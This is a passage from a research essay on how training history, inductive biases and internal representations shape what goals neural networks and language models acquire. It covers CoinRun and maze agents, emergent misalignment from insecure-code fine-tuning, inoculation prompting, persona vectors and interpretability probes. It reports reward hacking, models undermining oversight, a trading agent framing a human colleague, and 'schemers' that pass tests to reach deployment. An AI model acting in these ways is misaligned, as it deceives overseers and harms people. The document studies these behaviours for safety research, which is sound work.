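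In one version, half of the tokens appeared only in the first role, as x or p, and the other half only in the second role, as y or q. A network could then succeed without comparing tokens, by learning which tokens in third place go with the answer p and which go with q. To find out what the networks had learned, Li and Webb swapped the roles of the two sets. After the swap, the rule still gives the right answer, but those associations give the wrong one.

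With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks did nearly perfectly on patterns like those in training but failed after the swap. With 10,000 tokens, they passed both tests. The rule and the associations fit the training data perfectly in both cases. Results were similar for transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and for a simpler kind of network without attention, so the architecture didn't determine whether the networks learned the rule or the associations.

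Simplicity bias is a plausible explanation. The rule is no more complicated for 10,000 tokens than for 100, but the list of associations is 100 times longer. The larger vocabulary makes the associations a more complex solution, which may lower their prior odds even though it provides no evidence against them.

The size of the network and the length of training also mattered. In a version with 50 tokens that could each fill either role, a large network first solved the task another way and developed an internal representation of the rule only after much more training. A network about 160 times smaller already had that representation when it first did well. A prediction based on inductive bias may therefore have to specify when training will stop.

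### When does a bias predict what one agent will do?

If one feature is far easier to extract than the others, or one solution far simpler, a developer can reasonably predict the outcome of a single training run. The passive sentences are one example, and Li and Webb's two vocabularies seem to be another. CoinRun may be a third, since agents with different seeds all tended to run past the coin, but nobody predicted that result beforehand from a measured bias.

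When the alternatives are more evenly matched, as with the red and green grids or BERT's swapped sentences, a developer can at best predict the spread of outcomes across training runs. This is useful to someone who plans to train many agents, but someone who will deploy only one can't tell from the spread which feature that agent pursues. Measuring the spread also requires training many agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train hundreds of small ones, but they consider such experiments infeasible for the most advanced models.

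In other cases, the biases support neither kind of prediction, because nobody knows which biases matter. The researchers expected the agents trained on a red line to clearly favor one feature, but the agents divided evenly. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that researchers still can't precisely compare the biases of architectures except by testing them, and that matching a bias to a dataset is largely a matter of trial and error.

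Tests of a finished model may not help much with new kinds of situation either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tracked each model's scores on seven off-distribution test sets during training. A model that improves at its training task will probably improve on all of the tests, so they subtracted the score they would expect given its performance on the training task. They then checked whether a model that did better than expected on one test also did so on another.

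The study found no general pattern in how scores on different tests were related. Scores on the same two tests could rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another, and larger models weren't more consistent. One large OPT model scored 86% on one test set and 49.7%, about chance, on another. The study covered only sentence inference, and its models learned from at most 128 examples. Still, it gives developers reason to be careful about using an agent's choice between a yellow gem and a red line to predict what it will do with a green line.

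### Are the biases part of the history?

A historical theorist can reply that the full training history includes the architecture, starting weights and learning algorithm, and the biases they produce. If two goals earned the same rewards but the biases favour one of them, the full history does too.

A historical theorist can indeed use extractability or simplicity to predict what an agent will do. But these biases support the theory only if they also help determine what the agent wants. On Papineau's rule, what the agent wants depends on which effect of its inner state led training to keep that state.

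In the calculation by Mingard and colleagues, training data rule out the functions that don't fit them. Any difference in probability among the remaining functions comes from the prior probability P(f), which depends on the network before training. An inductive bias may therefore explain why an agent came to seek yellow things, but training didn't favour yellow-seeking over line-seeking, because both earned the same reward.

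Something similar could happen in evolution. Suppose mutations for red shells arise nine times as often as mutations for blue ones, and both colours hide a snail equally well. We could predict that most populations of these snails will turn red, even though selection favours the shell's colour for hiding the snail and does not favour red over blue.

The theorist could change the rule to say that an agent wants whichever rewarded feature its biases made it most likely to pursue. This rule would be wrong about one agent in ten or so if the odds were 9 to 1, and would give no answer if they were even, as with the red and green grids. Adding each agent's starting weights and the exact order of its mazes could distinguish the agents, but the theorist would probably have to rerun the training to get a prediction.

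The reply works better for a response-based theory such as Neander's, on which content depends on what a system was selected for responding to. Biases affect which responses a network develops, and so which ones training can reinforce. If an agent learns to find the line in the green grid, and training keeps this response because it leads to reward, then the agent's history selected it for responding to green. A developer who knows which features are easy to extract can make an informed guess, before testing the agent, about which feature it was selected for responding to. But the developer could make the same prediction from extractability, without a theory of what the agent wants.

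Some biases more plausibly belong to a history of selection, because earlier training produced them. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes experiments with RoBERTa, a language model first trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The researchers then fine-tuned it on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. Versions that had been trained on enough text tended to apply the grammatical rule. Earlier training therefore partly determined which rule the model was likely to adopt in fine-tuning, and a historical theorist can fairly ask what that training selected for.

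## What settles it in language models, which start from concepts already learned?

The CoinRun agents started from random weights, so they had only the game to learn from. By the time developers fine-tune a language model, it has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, and developers have usually trained it as a helpful assistant too. It can tell Spanish from French, secure code from insecure code, and an honest adviser from a dishonest one. Fine-tuning only has to change what the model does with these distinctions.

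However, several of the concepts a model already has may fit the same training answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. The training answers fit the rule "use Spanish and capitals for mathematics" just as well as "always use Spanish and capitals".

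### One behaviour, several motivations

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a method for working out which motivations training is likely to produce. It treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the system does. Training selects a pattern if the pattern's influence grows. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about a certain outcome. Describing a system as having motivations is a way of modelling its behaviour, and doesn't imply that the network has separate parts for beliefs and motivations.

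The method starts with a causal graph of the selection process. Take a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a second model that grades its work. In simplified form, its graph is

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power.

We judge how strongly training favours a motivation by finding its outcome on the graph and asking whether pursuing that outcome would increase the motivation's influence.

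Very different motivations can earn equally high reward in training. An agent that wants reward will pass the tests and please the grader. An agent that wants passed tests and good grades for their own sake will do the same if it gives each the right weight. An agent that wants long-term power will also do this if it realizes that it must earn reward to keep its influence until deployment. Researchers call an agent with this plan a schemer.

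These agents might behave differently if developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward would accept, even if the developers then tried to train the tendency away. A schemer would have a reason to refuse, because accepting could keep it from being deployed. The motivation the developers intended may do worse in training than any of these, because an agent that only wants to write correct code will sometimes lose reward if some of the tests are wrong.

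Different motivations can earn the same reward, so the behavioural selection model also uses a prior to compare them, much like the 9 to 1 odds for yellow-seeking over line-seeking. The text a network learned from affects this prior, and a bias towards simplicity may too. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which also makes schemers more likely, but a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for reward, and training may favour agents that skip this step. The model gives no numbers for these effects, so it can narrow the list of motivations but not reduce it to one.

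Schemers are an awkward case for a historical theory of content. A schemer would gain power only after deployment, so that power can't have helped cause training to select its desire. Papineau's rule would therefore seem to count the desire as one for reward or for passing tests, and leave out the desire for power that makes the schemer dangerous. Papineau could again appeal to the desire's component concepts, such as the concept of power, which the network acquired from text, but then the history of rewards would no longer fix the desire's content.

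In a 2026 clarification, Mallen accepted an objection that the model leaves out reflection. A capable system might think about its goals and change them, perhaps under the influence of other AI systems, much as culture changes what people want. Mallen thinks this could be the main cause of the goals such systems pursue. The model also ignores the order of events. An agent caught cheating early in training may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded.

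### From insecure code to unrelated harm

Fine-tuning experiments show how far a model can go beyond the behaviour in its training examples. In the best-known one, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes and no warning about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of this kind. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users intend.

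Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code and showed no broad misalignment. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. It also answered the standard questions normally, so the insecure answers alone can't explain the original model's misalignment. The researchers suggested that someone who slips security holes into a customer's program probably has bad intentions, while someone who helps a teacher needn't have any.

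Emergent misalignment is less regular than this experiment might suggest. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and tested them with 240 unfinished sentences. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

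GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds tested, and three more did so with only one. The two that became misaligned with both seeds each had more than 200 billion weights, and misalignment tended to increase with size (r = 0.67). But size can't be the whole explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights showed one of the strongest effects in the original study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets.

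Other training data can produce the effect more readily. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts between 27% and 35% of the time. Small details of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the responses was mostly responsible for how quickly a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

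### Why doesn't the lesson stay narrow?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why a model that learns to write insecure code usually changes in other ways too. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary of this work, narrow and broad misalignment have distinct representations inside the network, and fine-tuning produces the broad kind by default. Turner and colleagues suggest, according to Tan and colleagues, that the general solution may be more "stable".

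Another possible reason is simplicity. If a model already has something like a malicious character available, training can strengthen it everywhere. To strengthen it only for Python requests, the network would also need a condition that switches it on. But this does not explain why many open models did not become consistently misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on insecure code.

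Schreiber and Goldstein's models could evidently write insecure code before they showed much sign of a wider change, which also complicates the idea that a general willingness to do harm produces the code. Of the copies saved during each model's training, the last one that showed no significant sign of broad misalignment had already learned, on average, 93% of the coding task. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after eight of 40 training steps.

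With other data the change seems more gradual. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell, for example in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and that changing the learning schedule didn't lead to a meaningfully different solution. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found it harder to separate the task from the side effect with medical data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers the loss by shifting the model's general tendencies and, at the same time, by teaching it tendencies tied to a context, such as a code template. After a model has mastered the task, the general shift can still lower its loss a little.

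The connections a model has learned may also surprise its developers. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes in the arts, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nobody reading the training examples would have found anything harmful in them, yet the model became more likely to give misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### The same answers under a different instruction

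If the concept that covers an answer affects what a model learns from it, developers should be able to change what the model learns without changing the answer. Tan and colleagues tested this with their Spanish answers in capital letters. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training conversation, as a system prompt, and removed it after training. The model then answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction during training was instead to capitalize everything, the model later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

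The researchers call this inoculation prompting. Their explanation starts from how fine-tuning works. For a prompt x and a training answer y, the loss is

−log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose that the model would use Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it. The part of the loss due to the choice of language then drops from about 4.6 to 0.01. Training has almost nothing left to correct about the language, so it has little reason to change the model's default. The capitals are still unexpected, and the model learns them.

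The meaning of the instruction matters, not just its presence. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented most of the emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also worked. It reduced misalignment from the unusual tastes too, which suggests the model had somehow connected those tastes with malice.

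In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. Then they fine-tuned it on answers with both traits. In this second round, "You are Bob" limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction would have, although "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The first round of training therefore affected what the model learned from the second.

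In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a shortcut like those in earlier experiments. They trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower score. The test reversed this pattern. Models trained with an instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher did much better on the test than models trained without it, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

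Wichers and colleagues also tested whether instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning were better at preventing the model from learning it. The two measures had correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat on coding tests before fine-tuning, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned, which the simple explanation in terms of surprise doesn't predict. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

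### Behaviour that comes back with the context

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour, but only for certain contexts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models whose prompts included an added sentence learned to exploit a loophole in nearly every training attempt, but they almost stopped without it.

A trained behaviour can return in a much wider range of contexts than the original instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. During training, the system prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with the answer format used in the 90 examples, most of the models nearly always gave their name as Hitler if the instruction was present and almost never did without it. But an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the Hitler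 persona in a substantial share of answers.

Mixing harmful examples with good ones had a similar result. When 20% of the recipes used to train GPT-4o were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip. The comparison model that had written insecure code for teachers had seemed aligned, but a GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled its training requests. The GPT-4o version showed almost no such effect.

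Here the training history helps developers decide where to look for triggers. Someone who knows that a model learned from poisoned fish recipes has a reason to ask it about fishing, which others would be unlikely to think of. The history doesn't reveal every trigger, as the instruction never to adopt unexpected characters shows.

A capable model may recognize that it is being tested. If it behaves well when it suspects a test, developers can't be sure that it would do so otherwise. Langosco and colleagues didn't face this problem when they made the wall in CoinRun permeable, since a small network trained on one game presumably has no concept of being tested. According to the behavioural selection model, a schemer would try to pass the developers' tests, so passing does little to distinguish it from a model with the intended motivation.

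### When models learn to cheat

Most of these experiments trained models on example answers. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model find its own ways to earn reward, including ones the developers didn't intend. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a program assigns it, for example by ending a coding test before any checks run.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's production training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that these models also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. If the prompt during training presented cheating as acceptable, models still cheated but were much less misaligned elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction at 75% to 90%. They also report that later safety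 training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Attempts to reproduce this with open models have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models readily learned to cheat when the prompts described how, but wider misalignment varied a lot. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. An Olmo model with 7 billion weights that had learned about the cheats from specially written documents did so in 65% of cases with one random seed and 39% with another. On most of the other tests, its rates were 10% or lower. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, but they consider the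 rates too low and the error bars too wide to say much about it.

Jose and Stastny obtained a clearer result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't learned to cheat.

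They then tested whether teaching a model beforehand that cheating was acceptable would remove the need to change the prompts later. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

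Documents of this kind could shape what a model learned later if they created a new connection. After a model had read that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, it began to judge actions that way more often once it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think the first set of documents failed because it had to override a connection between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from ordinary text. They tested only one model, and a much larger set of documents might have worked. But their result is a reason not to rely on what a model says about its values to predict what it will learn.

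Yudelson and Ivanov found no such connection in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The models also cheated in some new settings, including a chess environment, but showed essentially no wider misalignment. Telling them during training that reward hacking was evil, which might have taught them to think of themselves as disobedient, made no difference.

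Both models did become broadly misaligned after training on example answers, so they were susceptible to the effect. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement learning taught them specific tricks, not a general disposition. They also suggest that the documents in earlier experiments may have led models to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. Such documents can't be necessary, since Jose and Stastny's model became misaligned without them, though its prompts did describe the cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov also may not have trained for long enough.

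### How much history does a prediction need?

In several of these experiments, a record of the outputs that training reinforced would have poorly predicted what the model did next. Models trained on the same Spanish answers went on to answer in either English or Spanish, and models trained on the same insecure code either became misaligned or gave normal answers on the standard questions. But historical theorists can also consider the circumstances in which a behaviour is rewarded. Dretske's theory already includes them, since his bird learns to peck when it sees red. A history that includes the instruction that came with each answer explains much more of the difference.

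The instruction has this effect only because of what the model learned earlier. A prompt can have the same effect without fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful financial content in a model's prompt. When the examples were presented as demonstrations, 32.4% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same content was presented as documents. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how an already trained network responded to the framing.

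A historical theorist can count that earlier training as part of the full history, but nobody could easily have worked out from the vast training text that a taste for recorder solos would go with malice. Tan and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning a model and testing it. Wichers and colleagues made their predictions by trying instructions on the model before fine-tuning, rather than by examining the text it had learned from.

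It is also unclear what the training history selected for. Learning to predict text would have favoured a network that could anticipate what malicious characters do, which is different from favouring one that acts like them. Fine-tuning on insecure code then favoured writing insecure code. If a general willingness to do harm helped the model produce that code, fine-tuning selected for the willingness too, but if the model could produce the code just as well without it, the willingness was only a by-product. The early copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 support the by-product view, though a general shift towards harm may still have helped to lower the loss later in training. The training examples are the same on both accounts, so a theorist would have to look inside the network to find out what was producing the answers.

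## Can the network's internal representations show which feature it pursues?

Researchers who look inside a network can ask three separate questions: whether it encodes a feature, whether its behaviour depends on that feature, and whether the feature is its goal. An agent navigating a maze has to encode where the walls are, and it would take different steps if they moved, but the walls aren't its goal.

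### Reading a feature and altering it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations encode a feature, researchers usually train a probe, a simple program that predicts the feature from them. If a probe trained on one layer's activations can distinguish mazes with cheese on the left from mazes with cheese on the right, that layer contains information about the cheese's position.

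A network may never use the information its internal representations carry. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a brain state could carry information relevant to an animal's goals, in a form that other parts of the brain could easily read, and still not affect what the animal does.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They took a probe for truth and split the activations it read into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features by how heavily the probe relied on them, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100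 of both rankings. Removing features from this shared group changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

A feature can also affect a network's output when probes find little information about it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. Swapping some activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. So if a probe failed to find the coin in a CoinRun agent, this wouldn't prove that the coin had no influence on the agent's behavior.

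A feature that affects behaviour may still be only a cue. To show that it is a goal, researchers would have to shift the agent's target and check that the agent reaches the new one from different starting points and around unfamiliar obstacles. They would also have to check whether anything else attracts the agent.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to reach a marked square in a grid. Probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But when a grid contained a key and no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model collected it about 67% of the time.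 Finding the assigned goal represented inside a network therefore doesn't rule out other influences on the network's behaviour.

### Cheese and corner in one network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region in the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others.

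To look for a pattern in this behaviour, the researchers first collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese if it was near the corner, a few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even when the number of steps was the same, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent can get its reward.

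Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. If so, neither "it pursues the cheese" nor "it pursues the corner" describes the network well.

The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They found 11 channels by eye that were most active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the agent mostly through the cheese's location, though other information in them has some influence.

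The result was weaker by another measure, the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves across every free square in 30 mazes. The probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.5% to 0.6% in both cases. The difference between the two cheese conditions is small, though the researchers note that the average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

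The most striking test was an edit to one activation. The layer has 32,768 activations, and the researchers set just one of them, in channel 55, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well such edits worked, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for each target square:

score = [π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ)]^(1/t).

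Here t is the number of moves on the shortest path to the target, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent at square s makes the move a that stays on that path. Taking the t-th root makes scores for long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

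Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference in the network's activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. When they subtracted this difference as the agent ran, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference instead didn't make the agent seek cheese more. Adding a similar difference for the corner increased the agent's attraction to the corner, but subtracting it didn't reduce the attraction.

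This is good evidence that the cheese's location, as these channels encode it, helps guide the agent. But the researchers predicted "cheese" or "corner" from distances in the maze rather than from the agent's internals, using a model they had fitted to its behaviour in thousands of new mazes.

### Changing what a model learns

In 2025, two groups used internal representations to influence how language models generalize. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning. Developers first find the directions in a model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove whatever part of the activations lies along those directions. For activations h and a single direction u of length 1, the model continues with

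h − (h · u)u.

The training answers still fit both the wanted and the unwanted concept, but the model can no longer use the unwanted one to produce them. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. The method requires people to interpret each model's features and decide which to remove.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors. Each is a model's average activation when its responses show a trait, minus its average activation when they show the opposite. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers can monitor a trait with its vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations. In a variant called preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove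 it afterwards. As in inoculation prompting, this reduces the training pressure to strengthen the trait.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments. In each, the training data showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. Preventative steering was one of the better existing methods and concept ablation did less well on average, but results varied a lot between experiments and the confidence intervals were wide. In three experiments, the researchers chose unwanted traits that a prompt couldn't reliably bring out. Preventative steering worked in two of them, and concept ablation did only slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods.

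The researchers' own method suppressed the unwanted trait more successfully. They trained a small set of extra weights to produce that trait, attached them during fine-tuning, and then discarded them. But the versions that suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly also tended to preserve less of the wanted one. Riché and colleagues say it would be more convenient to predict which method will work best before training or early in it.

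All of these methods require developers to know which feature they don't want the network to pursue. A developer who had noticed that the coin was always next to the wall could try to remove the representation of the wall from an agent's activations during training, but could also just move the coin.

Persona vectors may last through later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken early in a model's training on text still steered the finished assistant. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on concepts a model already has. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits responded to steering much better than others, which is a reason for caution about using the vectors as controls.

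### Forecasts from inside the network

Some researchers have tried to use a network's internals alone to predict how it will generalize. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The strings that a network had to accept were all properly nested and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while those it had to reject had neither property. A network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The string ")(" separates the two rules because it has one bracket of each kind but isn't nested.

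The researchers examined each network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each token, to predict which rule the network would apply to such strings. For this analysis, they ran the networks only on strings like those in training. Some heads responded to whether the closing brackets up to a given point outnumbered the opening ones, which matters for nesting but not for counting. Networks with these heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The heads still helped predict the rule after the researchers accounted for the networks' size and training settings.

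When the researchers disabled the heads, however, some turned out to have been working against the nesting rule. An internal sign can therefore predict behaviour without producing it. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair with tolerance to painkillers. They had to test many similar networks on the new strings to learn that the sign was reliable. A developer with a single network of a new kind would not have those results to rely on.

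Some of the networks classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule in training, because it would have given the wrong answer for many of the training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it, but only for strings like those they were trained on. Someone who watched only the network's behavior in training could easily miss a rule like this.

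The bracket networks had no goals. A study closer to the question of motivation is *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, in which Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training a language model on one value would change its commitment to others. They trained separate copies of four models on each of 49 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. Before this training, they measured how similar the values' representations were in each model's activations. The best of these measures had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the changes that followed, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. Liu and colleagues estimate that methods of this type could reach at most 0.89.

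In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast similar side effects from models' behaviour and from descriptions of the experiment. For instance, training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best predictor of how fine-tuning would change one model was how the same training changed other models (correlation 0.71). Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, based on descriptions of the experiment, reached about 0.35. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, because the traits, models and measures were different. But they suggest that a developer may learn more from a trial run on another model than from current methods of reading the original model's internal representations.

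Forecasts can also badly misjudge the size of a change even when they predict its direction correctly. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted before training that a Qwen model would show one unintended behaviour 23.2% of the time. After training, the rate was 63.4%. Methods that searched the training data for keywords or related meanings had predicted no change. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a more successful forecast of reward hacking from signals recorded during training. It warns that training runs sometimes differ substantially, which makes a forecast from a single run uncertain.

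None of these studies predicts which of two objects an agent will head for. Brown and Young did predict this, but they used the agents' sequence of training tasks, not their internals. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting failures to generalize is still a significant challenge for research on network internals.

### What is the internal state about?

Suppose a researcher finds an activation in a CoinRun agent that is high whenever the coin and the end wall are in view. The two are always in view together in the training levels, so a probe trained on those levels can't show whether the activation represents the coin or the wall. This is Fodor's objection applied to a state inside the network. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlation alone can't determine what such a state represents. They add that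 larger networks offer more chances for activations to match some outside property by accident.

The philosopher Steve Petersen and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth discuss a related problem in the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. They imagine an activation that is high for horses and sometimes for a cow at night. It could be a horse detector that makes mistakes, or a detector of horses and cows at night that works perfectly. Researchers who looked only at what correlates with the activation would have to choose the second description, so they could never find that the network was wrong.

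Petersen's solution is the historical theory. If training shaped the activation to indicate horses, then it represents horses, and activating in response to a cow is an error. Wentworth concludes that researchers would have to study the selection pressures in training as well as the finished network, though he doesn't commit to the historical theory.

The original difficulty returns when training rewarded two features together, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. On a benefit-based theory, the activation represents the coin because the coin triggered the reward, even if the activation responded only to the wall. In that case, a researcher who labelled it "coin" would expect the wrong behaviour. On a response-based theory, what the activation represents depends on what it responded to in training, and the researcher has to separate the coin from the wall to find that out.

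Several replies to the dialogue doubted the historical solution. One commenter pointed out that evolution may never have selected against responding to cows at night, if none of our ancestors met a cow at night. The commenter suggested that what counts as a mistake might instead depend on future selection, so that the response is a mistake if later experience will remove it. But then two identical agents could represent different things today because their developers will train them differently next year.

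Another commenter proposed that a state is mistaken if it leads to wrong predictions. If someone who sees the cow confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, the torch will prove them wrong, whatever their evolutionary history. This test works well for CoinRun's critic, which predicts a high reward at the end of a level even when the coin is elsewhere and the reward doesn't come. We can call this an error without knowing how training produced it. The actor, however, only outputs moves, so running past the coin doesn't contradict any prediction.

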